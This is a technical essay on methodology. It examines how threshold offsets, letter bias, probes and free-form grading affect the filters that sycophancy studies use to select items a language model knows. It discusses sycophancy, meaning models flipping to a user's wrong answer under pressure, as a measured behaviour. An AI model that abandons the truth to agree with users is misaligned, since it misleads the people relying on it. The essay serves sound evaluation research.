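If an offset causes the failure, correcting it should restore accuracy. The conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each filled in with 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues chose a single threshold using 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, about the maximum calculated above.

Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) had used a similar rule. With two labels, this rule counts an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median probability over the dataset. Finding the median requires no labelled examples, but using it as the threshold assumes that half the items are true. If 90% were true, half the answers would still become NO.

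Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from a placeholder input such as "N/A", raised accuracy only to 55.9%. Its estimates varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, so the bias seems to depend on the prompt having real content.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold, with an accuracy of 81.4%. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Item margins with and without the examples had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples reordered some items but mostly moved the threshold. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning must have improved the judgements themselves.

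Villuri and colleagues then tested five models with three prompt phrasings, three pairs of meaningful answer words and both option orders, for a total of 90 configurations. Accuracy fell as the offset grew in either direction, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93 (−1 would mean that a larger offset always came with lower accuracy). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance regardless of the model.

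Some of this correlation is built in, because a larger offset must lower accuracy if the ranking stays the same. In the experiment, the ranking did stay roughly the same. For example, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, but its AUC only from 0.954 to 0.968. The offset depended on the wording. A threshold fitted on one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy on another when their offsets were similar, and 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

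Models can lean towards either YES or NO. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others.

Researchers can correct an offset even when a company hides its model's probabilities, as long as the interface lets them add a constant to a chosen token's logit. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes how to use this setting to place the threshold anywhere.

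### Offset, misaligned readout or absent knowledge

A model that always gives the same answer may have an offset, but it may also lack the knowledge, or have it in a form that doesn't affect the answer. To tell these cases apart, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the truth from the model's internal activations.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Does moving the threshold help? |
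|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | high | high | yes |
| Misaligned readout | near 0.5 | high | no |
| Absent knowledge | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | no |

In the 0.6B model, the probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data, compared with 0.887 for the margin. The offset was therefore the main problem, but the answer also did not reflect some information that the probe could detect. In the 8B model from the same family, the two AUCs differed by only 0.008.

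However, a good probe score doesn't always mean that the model has followed the argument. A probe given only the conclusions, without their premises, still reached 0.817, since an edited sentence often sounds less plausible. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things, this probe fell to 0.592, while the probe also given the premises reached 0.915. So the model uses the premises, but some of the 0.964 reflects plausibility, and the same is probably true of the margin.

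To remove plausibility as a factor, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, close to the 0.5 expected if the model did not know the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, so the model had partly worked out the answer, but its margin reflected only some of that knowledge.

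Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, give a clearer example of absent knowledge. They compressed a 0.8-billion-parameter model so that most of its weights could take only three values, and it then answered "A" to 98.6% of the four-option questions in MMLU. A linear probe found the right option only 26.7% of the time, where chance is 25%, while the same kind of probe reached 43.8% on the model before compression. A better threshold therefore could not have recovered the right answers, even though the preference for "A" looks like an offset. A linear probe can, however, miss knowledge in a more complicated form.

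In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) argues for misaligned readout over an offset as the explanation for wrong answers. He gave models simple negated statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked whether they were true or false. Two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, answered "False" almost every time. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in both models. But the models' own answer scores had a d of only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.27, where chance is 0.5. Laubrock points out that an offset moves all scores equally, so it cannot push a ranking below chance. A researcher could not have distinguished these two models from Qwen3-0.6B by their answers alone.

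The models may have answered according to whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". A probe trained on the plain statements made this mistake when Laubrock applied it to the negated ones, though he did not test whether the models' answers matched the probe's item by item. Training on example dialogues fixed the problem in both models. Two other base models judged the negated statements perfectly without this training.

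These findings are about negation. On ordinary knowledge tests, probes seem to recover less knowledge that the models' answers miss. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the accuracy of probes with that of the answers from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes were at most 0.2 percentage points better on the science questions of MMLU and on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA they were about 20 points better, reaching 76–80%. But a decision tree reached almost 80% on TruthfulQA without being given the questions, so the probes may have learned cues in the options rather than read the model's knowledge.

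When a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, the gap also doesn't show which failure caused it. On questions about social bias where "undetermined" was the right answer about half the time, Llama 3.1 8B chose it in only 13–27% of cases. Park and colleagues attribute such gaps to a mismatch between what the model encodes and what it outputs, and they correct them by changing the activations. But an offset in one option's score would also make the model choose that option too rarely, so comparing the options' scores would be an easier first test.

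### Reversed letters and missing answer words

Villuri and colleagues also found failures that their correction could not fix. In another 30 configurations, they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, telling the models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one option order, the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Accuracy after the best correction was about 50%. Reversing the sign of the margin would have given an AUC of 0.97, so the model had clearly distinguished true from false but swapped the letters.

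*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) suggests that a model may choose an option first and its letter afterwards. In two models, probes could read the position of the winning option just after the model had processed the last option, but could read the letter only shortly before the model answered. A model that works this way can choose the right option and still give the wrong letter.

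Free-form replies can also be marked wrong because they lack the expected answer words. The 8B model's free-form accuracy was 84.8%, lower than the smaller 4B model's 93.2%, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and Villuri and colleagues counted them as errors. It was right on 93.7% of the remaining replies. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2% accuracy over all 1,200 trials.

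Reading the scores doesn't always help in such cases. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked for a forecast of the number of readers who would get it right. Three Qwen3 models began by answering the quoted question with a letter. The scorer compared only the probabilities of the permitted numbers, and the forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49. Starting the models' replies with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62. Comparing the probabilities of two answer words is therefore safer if the researcher also records their combined probability.

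### What an accuracy filter discards

Researchers who study sycophancy often keep only the items that a model answered correctly without pressure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), for example, tests for sycophancy on items that the model got right. If "right" means only that the model answered one prompt correctly, an offset can determine which items qualify.

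This filter would keep all 600 true conclusions and discard all 600 false ones if applied to the answers of Qwen3-0.6B. With the threshold at the median, the model would be right on 81% of the items (486 true conclusions and 486 false ones). The filter therefore discards 486 false conclusions that the model can classify correctly, and keeps 114 true ones that it answers correctly only because it always answers YES.

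Which items pass the filter also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, the same model answered YES 564 times and NO 556 times, so the filter would also keep many false conclusions. Villuri and colleagues report that some wording changes switch a model from answering only YES to only NO, so a filter would keep only the true items under one wording and only the false items under the other.

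The order of the options can greatly change a model's answers. When Laubrock asked OLMo 2 whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, the model answered "AI" to 89% of them with one order and to none with the other. It could hardly tell the two kinds of message apart with either order, so a filter on correct answers would have kept items the model had only guessed.

It is less clear how often offsets cause this much trouble in practice. Villuri and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on synthetic tasks in English. The offset had already disappeared at 4 billion parameters, where fitting a threshold changed accuracy only from 92.3% to 92.7%. Base models showed the same difference between sizes, so instruction tuning does not seem to be the source. But studies of sycophancy do include small models, and the ones De Marez and colleagues tested start at 0.3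 billion parameters.

A filter can avoid the problem by comparing a true answer with a false one instead of comparing each with zero. If a constant b raises both margins, it drops out of the difference:

(m_true + b) − (m_false + b) = m_true − m_false.

In the capitals example, Canberra leads Sydney by 1.4 and Ottawa leads Toronto by 0.8, so the comparison keeps both pairs whatever the offset. Ankara trails Istanbul by 0.2, so that pair is discarded. The comparison would still discard the negated statements that Apertus ranked in reverse, although a probe could separate them. Unlike the offset, a preference for (A) doesn't cancel within a single lettered prompt, so De Marez and colleagues average the difference between the true answer and the bait over both option orders.

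## Requiring a preference for the truth under a neutral prompt

De Marez and colleagues call the lead of the true answer over the bait the *truth margin*. In symbols,

S_0 = log P(truth) − log P(bait),

where the 0 stands for the neutral prompt. S_t is the same difference under a pressure prompt t. In the earlier example, with logits of 5 for Canberra's letter and 3 for Sydney's, the margin is 2. A margin of zero means no preference, and a negative margin means that the model prefers the bait. The neutral-margin filter keeps an item only if S_0, averaged over both option orders, is above zero.

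Each item is a question with one bait. De Marez and colleagues took their questions from PlausibleQA, a dataset that supplies plausible wrong answers, and paired each true answer with five baits, one at a time. If a model ranks Sydney above Canberra and Canberra above Melbourne, the filter discards the Sydney item and keeps the Melbourne one. The filter runs separately for each model, so two models can end up with different items. To compare two models, the researchers used only the items that passed the filter for both, which can leave few questions. Their comparison of base models with instruction-tuned versions has 28,704 paired observations, but these come from only 87 questions.

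The threshold is zero partly because the researchers define a flip as a positive S_0 followed by a negative S_t, so an item that starts below zero cannot flip. Zero also means the same thing in every model. The margins of the instruction-tuned models had a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the base models, so a threshold of 2 would be much easier for an instruction-tuned model to exceed than for a base model.

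### Two readings of the reason for the rule

As mentioned earlier, De Marez and colleagues justify the rule with a brief remark about multiple-choice calibration, which has two possible readings.

One reading of the remark is that researchers shouldn't assume that knowledge will show up in this format. There are good grounds for this caution. The remark cites calibration results from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and left out smaller ones, which did poorly on many of their tests. The smallest model in the sycophancy study has 300 million. Calibration also improved when the prompt began with a few solved examples, but De Marez and colleagues' neutral prompts contain only the question, the two options and "Answer:".

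The other is that researchers shouldn't credit a model with knowledge when it has only made a well-calibrated guess. The rule doesn't prevent this. The model in the earlier example gives its preferred option a probability of 55% on every item and is right 55% of the time. Whenever it is right, its margin is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, so the filter keeps the item.

The rule therefore serves the first purpose but not the second. De Marez and colleagues seem to agree, since they use the free-form check to exclude lucky passes.

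### Cancelling a preference for a letter

Averaging over both orders removes a preference for a letter or a position. Let k be the model's preference for the true answer over the bait when neither letter nor position plays a part, and let b be the extra log-probability ratio that an answer gains from standing at (A) instead of (B). Then

- margin with the truth at (A) = k + b
- margin with the truth at (B) = k − b
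- average = [(k + b) + (k − b)] / 2 = k.

This assumes that the bias adds to the margin. The PriDe correction of Zheng and colleagues rests on the same assumption, since taking logarithms turns its product of prior and content into a sum. The advantage of averaging over estimating a single prior for a whole test is that b can differ between questions, as long as it is the same in both orders of each item.

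However, any two numbers can be written as k + b and k − b, so writing them this way doesn't establish that k is knowledge. Any effect that follows the text of the answer is part of k, including a preference for common names and any information the model uses to rule out the bait.

Papadatos and Freedman show what can happen without the averaging. For *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), they needed questions that a model could answer when the user gave no opinion. They showed Llama-2-7b-chat snippets of film reviews, half of them positive and half negative, with the options "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive". Their measure of confidence was

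exp(z_correct) / [exp(z_correct) + exp(z_incorrect)],

which is above 0.5 exactly when the truth margin for that one order is above zero. The model was right on 100% of the positive snippets and 15% of the negative ones. A filter on this prompt would have kept every positive snippet and thrown out most of the negative ones.

The researchers first suspected that the model preferred positive answers. When they swapped the options, it preferred "(B) Negative", which ruled that out and suggested a preference for the last option. But when they listed (B) above (A), the model preferred the first option, which showed that it was choosing the letter B regardless of position.

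As a remedy, they relabeled the options "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Accuracy became 75% on positive snippets and 96% on negative ones, raising the average from 57.5% to 85.5%. But because P always marks the positive answer, a preference for the letter N can't be told apart from a preference for the answer "negative", and reordering the options wouldn't cancel it. Either preference may explain why the two accuracies still differ, or positive snippets may simply be harder. With the original letters, averaging over both assignments of A and B would have cancelled any constant preference for B.

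Papadatos and Freedman also assumed that a 13-billion-parameter model would know whatever the 7-billion-parameter model knew, and filtered only with the smaller one. De Marez and colleagues avoid this assumption by filtering separately for each model.

### A wrong choice in one order

The average margin over the two orders can be positive even when the margin in one order is negative. Suppose the model has a slight preference for Canberra, with k = 0.5, and a strong preference for (A), with b = 2. The margin is +2.5 when Canberra is at (A) and −1.5 when it is at (B). The average is +0.5, so the item passes, although the model chooses Sydney without any pressure when Canberra is at (B).

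| k | b | Margin, truth at (A) | Margin, truth at (B) | Average | Filter | Right in both orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +5 | +1 | +3 | keeps | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 | keeps | yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | +2.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | keeps | no |
| −0.5 | 2 | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | discards | no |

The model is right in both orders only if k is larger than the size of b. The filter requires only that k is above zero, so it also keeps every item with k between zero and the size of b. Averaging over the two orders excludes the item in the last row. Testing it only with the truth at (A) would have kept it, although the model prefers the bait once the letter's effect is removed.

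Averaging probabilities instead of log-probabilities would not change which items pass. In the hard case, the model gives Canberra 92% of the two options' combined probability in one order and 18% in the other. The mean is 55%, also just above half. But 55% corresponds to a margin of only 0.21 rather than 0.5, so averaging probabilities would understate how strongly the model prefers the truth.

The hard case matters for what counts as a flip. If a user's remark lowers both margins by 1, they become +1.5 and −2.5, and the average falls from +0.5 to −0.5. De Marez and colleagues would record a flip. The model's preference has moved, but a user would see the same answers as before, because the model still chooses whichever of Canberra and Sydney is at (A).

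The researchers report only the margin averaged across orders, so it is hard to say how common such items are. They are probably rare among the larger instruction-tuned models, but the risk is greater for small base models. On the items that both versions of a model kept, the median margin rose by 10.75 from the base to the instruction-tuned version. The base margins on these items were all above zero, so at least half the instruction-tuned margins exceed 10.75, and only a very large letter preference could reverse a choice with such a margin.

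### Requiring the right choice after every swap

A researcher can exclude the hard case by requiring a correct choice in every arrangement instead of a positive average. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, do this for three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They began with 2,476 four-option questions from MMLU, mostly on science and medicine, and put each one through three screens before adding any user opinion:

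1. The correct option's letter must have the highest logit in the ordinary prompt.
2. The researchers exchange the letters of the correct option and a false one but leave the texts where they are. They do this once with each of the three false options.
3. They exchange the texts of the correct option and a false one but leave the letters where they are, again once with each false option.

After every swap, the model must prefer the letter that now marks the correct text. The filter removes any question on which the model fails at least one of the seven prompts.

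Chen and colleagues made the swaps mainly for a later experiment, in which they copied internal activations from one prompt to another to find where in the network a user's opinion takes effect. For this they needed prompts in which the right letter changes for a reason other than an opinion. They also wanted to know whether the model finds the answer among the options or reproduces a letter it has memorised along with the question.

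The two kinds of swap catch different biases. Suppose that an answer gains l from having the letter A and p from standing first. In a two-option version, with the truth first and lettered A, the margins are

- ordinary prompt: k + l + p
- letters exchanged: k − l + p
- texts exchanged: k − l − p.

With k = 1, l = 1.5 and p = −1.2, these come to 1.3, −1.7 and 0.7. The model answers correctly in both ordinary orders because its biases toward the letter A and toward the second position nearly offset each other. Only exchanging the letters reveals the letter bias. The average of the first and third margins is still k, so the neutral-margin filter would correctly classify this item as showing a weak preference for the truth.

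Chen and colleagues go too far in saying that the model "demonstrably knows" the questions that survive all three screens. The swaps establish that the model is choosing a text, since a model that always picks the same letter fails them, but it could still be choosing that text for the wrong reason. A greedy model that has no letter preference and favours one of the four texts for its familiar wording will pick that text after every swap. That text is the right one a quarter of the time, so a quarter of the questions about which the model knows nothing would still pass all seven prompts. If the model instead guessed at random on each prompt, only one in 256 would pass (a quarter, halved six times).

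One drawback of the stricter rule is that it discards items on which the model prefers the truth but has an even stronger letter preference. The models with the most letter bias would lose the most items and keep only those with the largest k. In a study of 56 models, this could make heavily biased models look more robust than they are. Researchers can report both measures, since correct choices in both orders are better evidence that a model answered correctly before the user intervened, while the average is a better measure of how far a pressure prompt moves the model's preference.

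### Facts the model does not know

The filter works poorly on facts the model has not learned at all. If the margins on such items are spread evenly on both sides of zero, half the items have a positive margin and pass. Averaging over answer orders doesn't help, because it removes the letter preference but leaves any accidental preference for one of the two names.

The effect on a whole test follows from the earlier formula for guessing. If the model knows a share K of the items, the share of lucky passes among the items kept is

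[(1 − K)/2] / [K + (1 − K)/2] = (1 − K)/(1 + K).

If a model knows 90% of the items, about 5% of the kept items are lucky guesses. That share rises to 33% if the model knows 50% of the items, and to 82% if it knows 10%. The filter is therefore least reliable for the weakest models, and a comparison between large and small models will mix differences in knowledge with differences in how they respond to pressure.

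Using five baits for each question doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and ranks the true answer and the five baits in an order unrelated to the truth. The true answer is equally likely to land in any of the six places. On average it ranks above half the baits. In five cases out of six it ranks above at least one, so the question stays in the data, and in one case out of six it ranks above all five.

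Real margins need not be symmetric around zero. If the bait is better known than the truth, as Sydney is, it will push the margin below zero for a model that hasn't learned the answer, and fewer than half of such items will pass. More than half will pass if the truth is the more familiar name. Raising the threshold above zero removes many accidental preferences, but an overconfident model can have a large margin even on a guess.

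An early use of the filter apparently failed in this way. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted to train Google's Flan-PaLM models to judge claims without regard to the user's opinion. They generated claims from 17 public datasets, such as a statement that a certain film review is positive, and added a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed. They reasoned that a model can't learn that the truth is independent of the user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth. They therefore asked each model whether it agreed with the claims in 100,000 training examples, with the professor removed, and deleted the examples that the model got wrong.

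Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that the user claimed to agree with. With the filter, the 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all of them. Without it, the model behaved erratically. But the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the false sums every time, however strictly its training data was filtered. It had done little better than chance on the training claims when the prompt left out the professor. The researchers suggest that it got some answers right by guessing. If so, the filter would have been useless, because about half of the model's 100,000 examples would have passed it even though the model knew hardly any of the answers.

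This is a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't test the small model's knowledge in any other way, and the model may have been too small to learn the lesson even from claims it understood. Before the extra training, it did beat chance on the absurd sums when no user gave an opinion. Unlike the later filter, theirs used the model's answer in a single order instead of an averaged margin, and it selected training data instead of test items. An averaged margin would have made no difference for a model that was truly guessing.

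The same experiment shows that the filter depends on what the options are. All 2,500 sums were false, so "Disagree" was always the right answer. Wei and colleagues swapped the options in half the prompts, so a preference for one letter can't explain the high scores, but a preference for the word "Disagree" could. They left out true sums because, in preliminary trials, the models could not reliably agree with them, as one would expect of models with a threshold offset towards disagreement. The larger models' near-perfect scores on prompts without a user's opinion are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that those models knew the sums were false.

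In an agree-or-disagree format, the truth margin compares the word "Disagree" with the word "Agree", so a bias towards either word directly affects k, and averaging over orders can't remove it. The rule is more trustworthy when the options are candidate answers to the same question, such as Canberra and Sydney, because no single word is right throughout the test.

### The truth against scattered errors

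A model can also have positive margins on all five baits without favouring the truth over falsehood as a whole. People who get a fact right all give the same answer, while people who get it wrong give many different ones. Suppose that half the statements about a country's capital in a model's training text are right and the other half are divided equally among five wrong cities. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives 0.5 to the truth and 0.1 to each wrong city. Its margin over every bait is

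ln(0.5/0.1) = ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

All five items pass, yet the model gives as much probability in total to false answers as to the true one. In general, if the half of the probability given to false answers is split equally among N of them, the margin is ln N. This is zero for one false answer and positive for two or more, so a researcher can raise the margin just by making the errors more varied.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, makes this objection and tests it. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution in the training text. In place of the pairwise comparison, he proposes a share:

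share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i)],

where the sum runs over every false solution that the error generator could have produced, 12 on average. A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many kinds of error there are.

For an 86-million-parameter model trained on text with random errors, the correct solution beat the false one from that text in 87.4% of pairs, but its share of the total probability was 59.0%. These figures are 37.4 and 9.0 points above chance, so the pairwise figure overstates the preference about fourfold.

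In another experiment, which isolates the cause, Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on errors from a single false rule, then on errors drawn from two false rules. Adding the second rule raised pairwise accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the models had not become better at favouring correct solutions.

The share is also biased against the truth, because small models assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training, and each string added to the sum lowers the truth's share further. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model without any false rule, it gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%. At 86 million parameters the share was 99.7%, so the comparison above is fairly safe.

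These experiments concern tiny models that score whole solutions rather than choose between two letters. The objection carries over to the sycophancy test only if a model's preference between the letters reflects the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. In that case, a researcher who wants to predict whether a user can talk the model into answering Sydney needs only the correct answer's lead over Sydney. That lead isn't enough to conclude that the model knows the capital, because the model might assign a higher probability to another wrong city.

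De Marez and colleagues already have the data for a rough correction, because they measured margins against five baits. If S_i is the margin over bait i, then P(bait i)/P(truth) = exp(−S_i), and the share of the truth among the six answers is

1 / [1 + Σ_i exp(−S_i)].

This comes to 50% with five margins of 1.6 and 80% with five margins of 3. The calculation treats margins from five separate prompts as if they came from one list, and it leaves out every wrong answer except the five baits. But it would separate questions on which the truth gets most of the probability from those on which it is only the most likely of many answers, each with a small share.

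### Hidden probabilities and reasoning models

To compute the margin, a researcher needs the probabilities of both letters. De Marez and colleagues tested only models with published weights, for which these probabilities are easy to get. Access varies for commercial models. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the option letters. Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models in the same test did not provide comparable probabilities.

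If a model's probabilities are hidden, a researcher can sample answers to the question repeatedly in each order and count them. This shows which option the model prefers, but isn't enough to measure a large margin. At a margin of 5, the model picks the bait about once in 150 tries, so a researcher who gets the truth twenty times out of twenty can't tell whether the margin is 5 or 10.

Even visible probabilities can mislead if the model doesn't begin its reply with its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of "A possible answer could be C", where the article "A" can be mistaken for a choice of (A). The paper's remedy is to write the start of the model's reply in advance. Chen and colleagues do the same by ending their prompts with "I believe the answer is (", which leaves the model little to write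 except a letter.

That doesn't solve the problem for models that reason before answering. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested how much the first token matters in a full written solution by forcing models to start with each of their 20 most likely first tokens, then letting them finish. On school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B assigned a probability of 0.995 to the most likely first token and only 0.0000003 to the twentieth. Their log-probabilities differ by about 15, yet the final answers were right almost equally often. For the base version of the model, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth.

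These tokens opened a worked solution and were not option letters, so the experiment doesn't test the truth margin. But it shows that a very large gap at the first token may have little to do with a reasoning model's final answer. A researcher could let the model reason and then measure the margin just before its final letter. By then the model has usually written its conclusion, and the margin mostly reflects that one piece of reasoning. Measuring the model's preference would require averaging the margin over many such pieces, in both option orders.

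## Requiring the right answer without options

The truth margin compares two answers that are already in the prompt. To find out whether a model can supply the right one itself, De Marez and colleagues remove the options. Their free-form check has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", 20 times without seeing any options.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compares each answer with the reference answer, "Canberra".
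3. The question stays in the data if at least one of the 20 answers is right.

Unlike the neutral-margin filter, this check keeps or discards the whole question, so a model that writes "Canberra" once passes for all five baits.

### One success in twenty

If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is (1 − p)^20, so

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p)^20.

The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

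| Chance of a right answer per attempt | At least 1 of 20 right | At least 10 of 20 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 64% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 88% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 1.4% | almost 0% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 59% | almost 0% |
| 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 36% |

A model is more likely to pass than to fail once p exceeds 3.4%. Requiring 20 successes causes the opposite problem, because a model that is right 95% of the time would fail on 64% of such questions.

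The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which De Marez and colleagues don't state. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives Sydney 90% and Canberra 10% would pass 88% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap between the two logits doubles, so Canberra's probability falls to 1.2% and the chance of passing to 22%. With greedy decoding, the model would write "Sydney" all 20 times and never pass.

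Most of the retained questions passed with far more than the one right answer required. The median was 19 right answers out of 20. The models were right all 20 times on 41.9% of the retained questions and at least 10 times on 74%. Only 6.6% passed with a single right answer.

These counts limit the number of lucky passes. A question with a p of 5% that passes has exactly one success 59% of the time. If such questions made up more than about 11% of the retained set, they alone would push the share of questions with a single success above 6.6%. By the same calculation, questions with a p of 1% can make up at most about 7% of the set, and those with a p of 10% at most about 21%.

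However, the counts combine models of very different sizes. Models that know more also contribute more questions, so the low counts may come mostly from the small models. In that case, a lax threshold could barely affect the overall average but still distort comparisons between small and large models.

### Grading free-form answers

The simplest way to grade an answer is to check whether it exactly matches the reference answer or an accepted alias. This rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers in unexpected wording, such as "Canberra, ACT". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The roughly 1,700 questions asked for people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. Exact matching recognised only 19–40% of the right answers, depending on the type of question.

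A language model that had the reference answer did much better. Gekhman and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B as the judge and gave it a short decision procedure to follow. Between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were right. It apparently missed no right answers, but this result is less certain. For the questions about spouses, the researchers checked 135 of the roughly 311,000 answers the judge rejected. Finding no mistakes in that sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, which would mean nearly 7,000 missed right answers, twice as many as the judge found.

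A judge can also work without a reference answer, but then it has to determine the correct answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compares these approaches on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can verify free-form answers. It measures each approach's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

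| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the most probable option text without a list | 0.07 |

A model of 1.7 billion parameters with the reference answer graded better than one of 671 billion parameters without it. The low figure for ordinary multiple choice is also a good reason to have a free-form check, because choosing the right option was weak evidence that the model could solve the same problem without options. These problems required working out an answer rather than remembering a fact, so the figure may be different for questions about capitals.

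The paper also compares automatic graders with people on questions from science and other academic subjects. When leading models judged answers without a reference, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted, which is the more harmful kind of error for the free-form check. Suppose a model never gives the right answer, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its answers, independently each time. The question then passes 18% of the time, just as if the model were right 1% of the time. If the model writes "Sydney" every time, the judge will probably give the same verdict every time, and the risk is closer to 1%.

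Wrong rejections matter much less. If a model answers correctly on 95% of attempts and the judge randomly rejects four out of five right answers, 19% of the attempts still count as successes, and the question passes 98.5% of the time. But a judge that always rejects the model's usual wording would exclude the question. Under a rule that required 20 successes, a single wrong rejection would exclude it.

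De Marez and colleagues show the judge the reference answer, which is safer than withholding it. On Gekhman and colleagues' questions about spouses, a much weaker judge with a reference accepted only about 130 of some 311,000 wrong answers. At that rate, the chance of the judge accepting at least one of 20 independent wrong answers is less than 1%.

De Marez and colleagues don't give their grading prompt, so it is unclear how their judge treats answers such as "Canberra or Sydney". *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* leaves open whether a matcher would wrongly accept vague or multiple answers. This could matter for base models, which may continue a question with a list of cities instead of one answer.

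Some questions are also unsuitable for this kind of grading. Human annotators removed more than half of the academic questions because they were not specific enough without options or had more than one right answer. A judge that sees only one reference answer may reject another correct one, and the filter would then discard a question that the model can answer.

### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

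Even with perfect grading, the check may discard facts that the model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such facts by asking each question 1,000 times. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the reference answer and used a linear probe to score every answer. On 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it.

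For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. At that rate, the model would pass a check with 20 attempts about 21% of the time. But the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers.

The probe may not always have measured the model's knowledge. Its training examples were right answers that exactly matched the dataset's wording and wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, so it could have learned to score answers higher for matching the style of the reference answers. However, the researchers found a similar gap without a probe. When they asked the models whether a given answer was true, the probability of "True" ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the probability of generating each answer did.

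Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show how such a gap can arise in training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. During training, they repeatedly tested whether each model could name the answer and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to name them, and for a time models judged well above chance but could name almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in one small model.

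The gap could also reappear with further training. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. So a model could fail the free-form check on a fact it once produced easily and still recognises.

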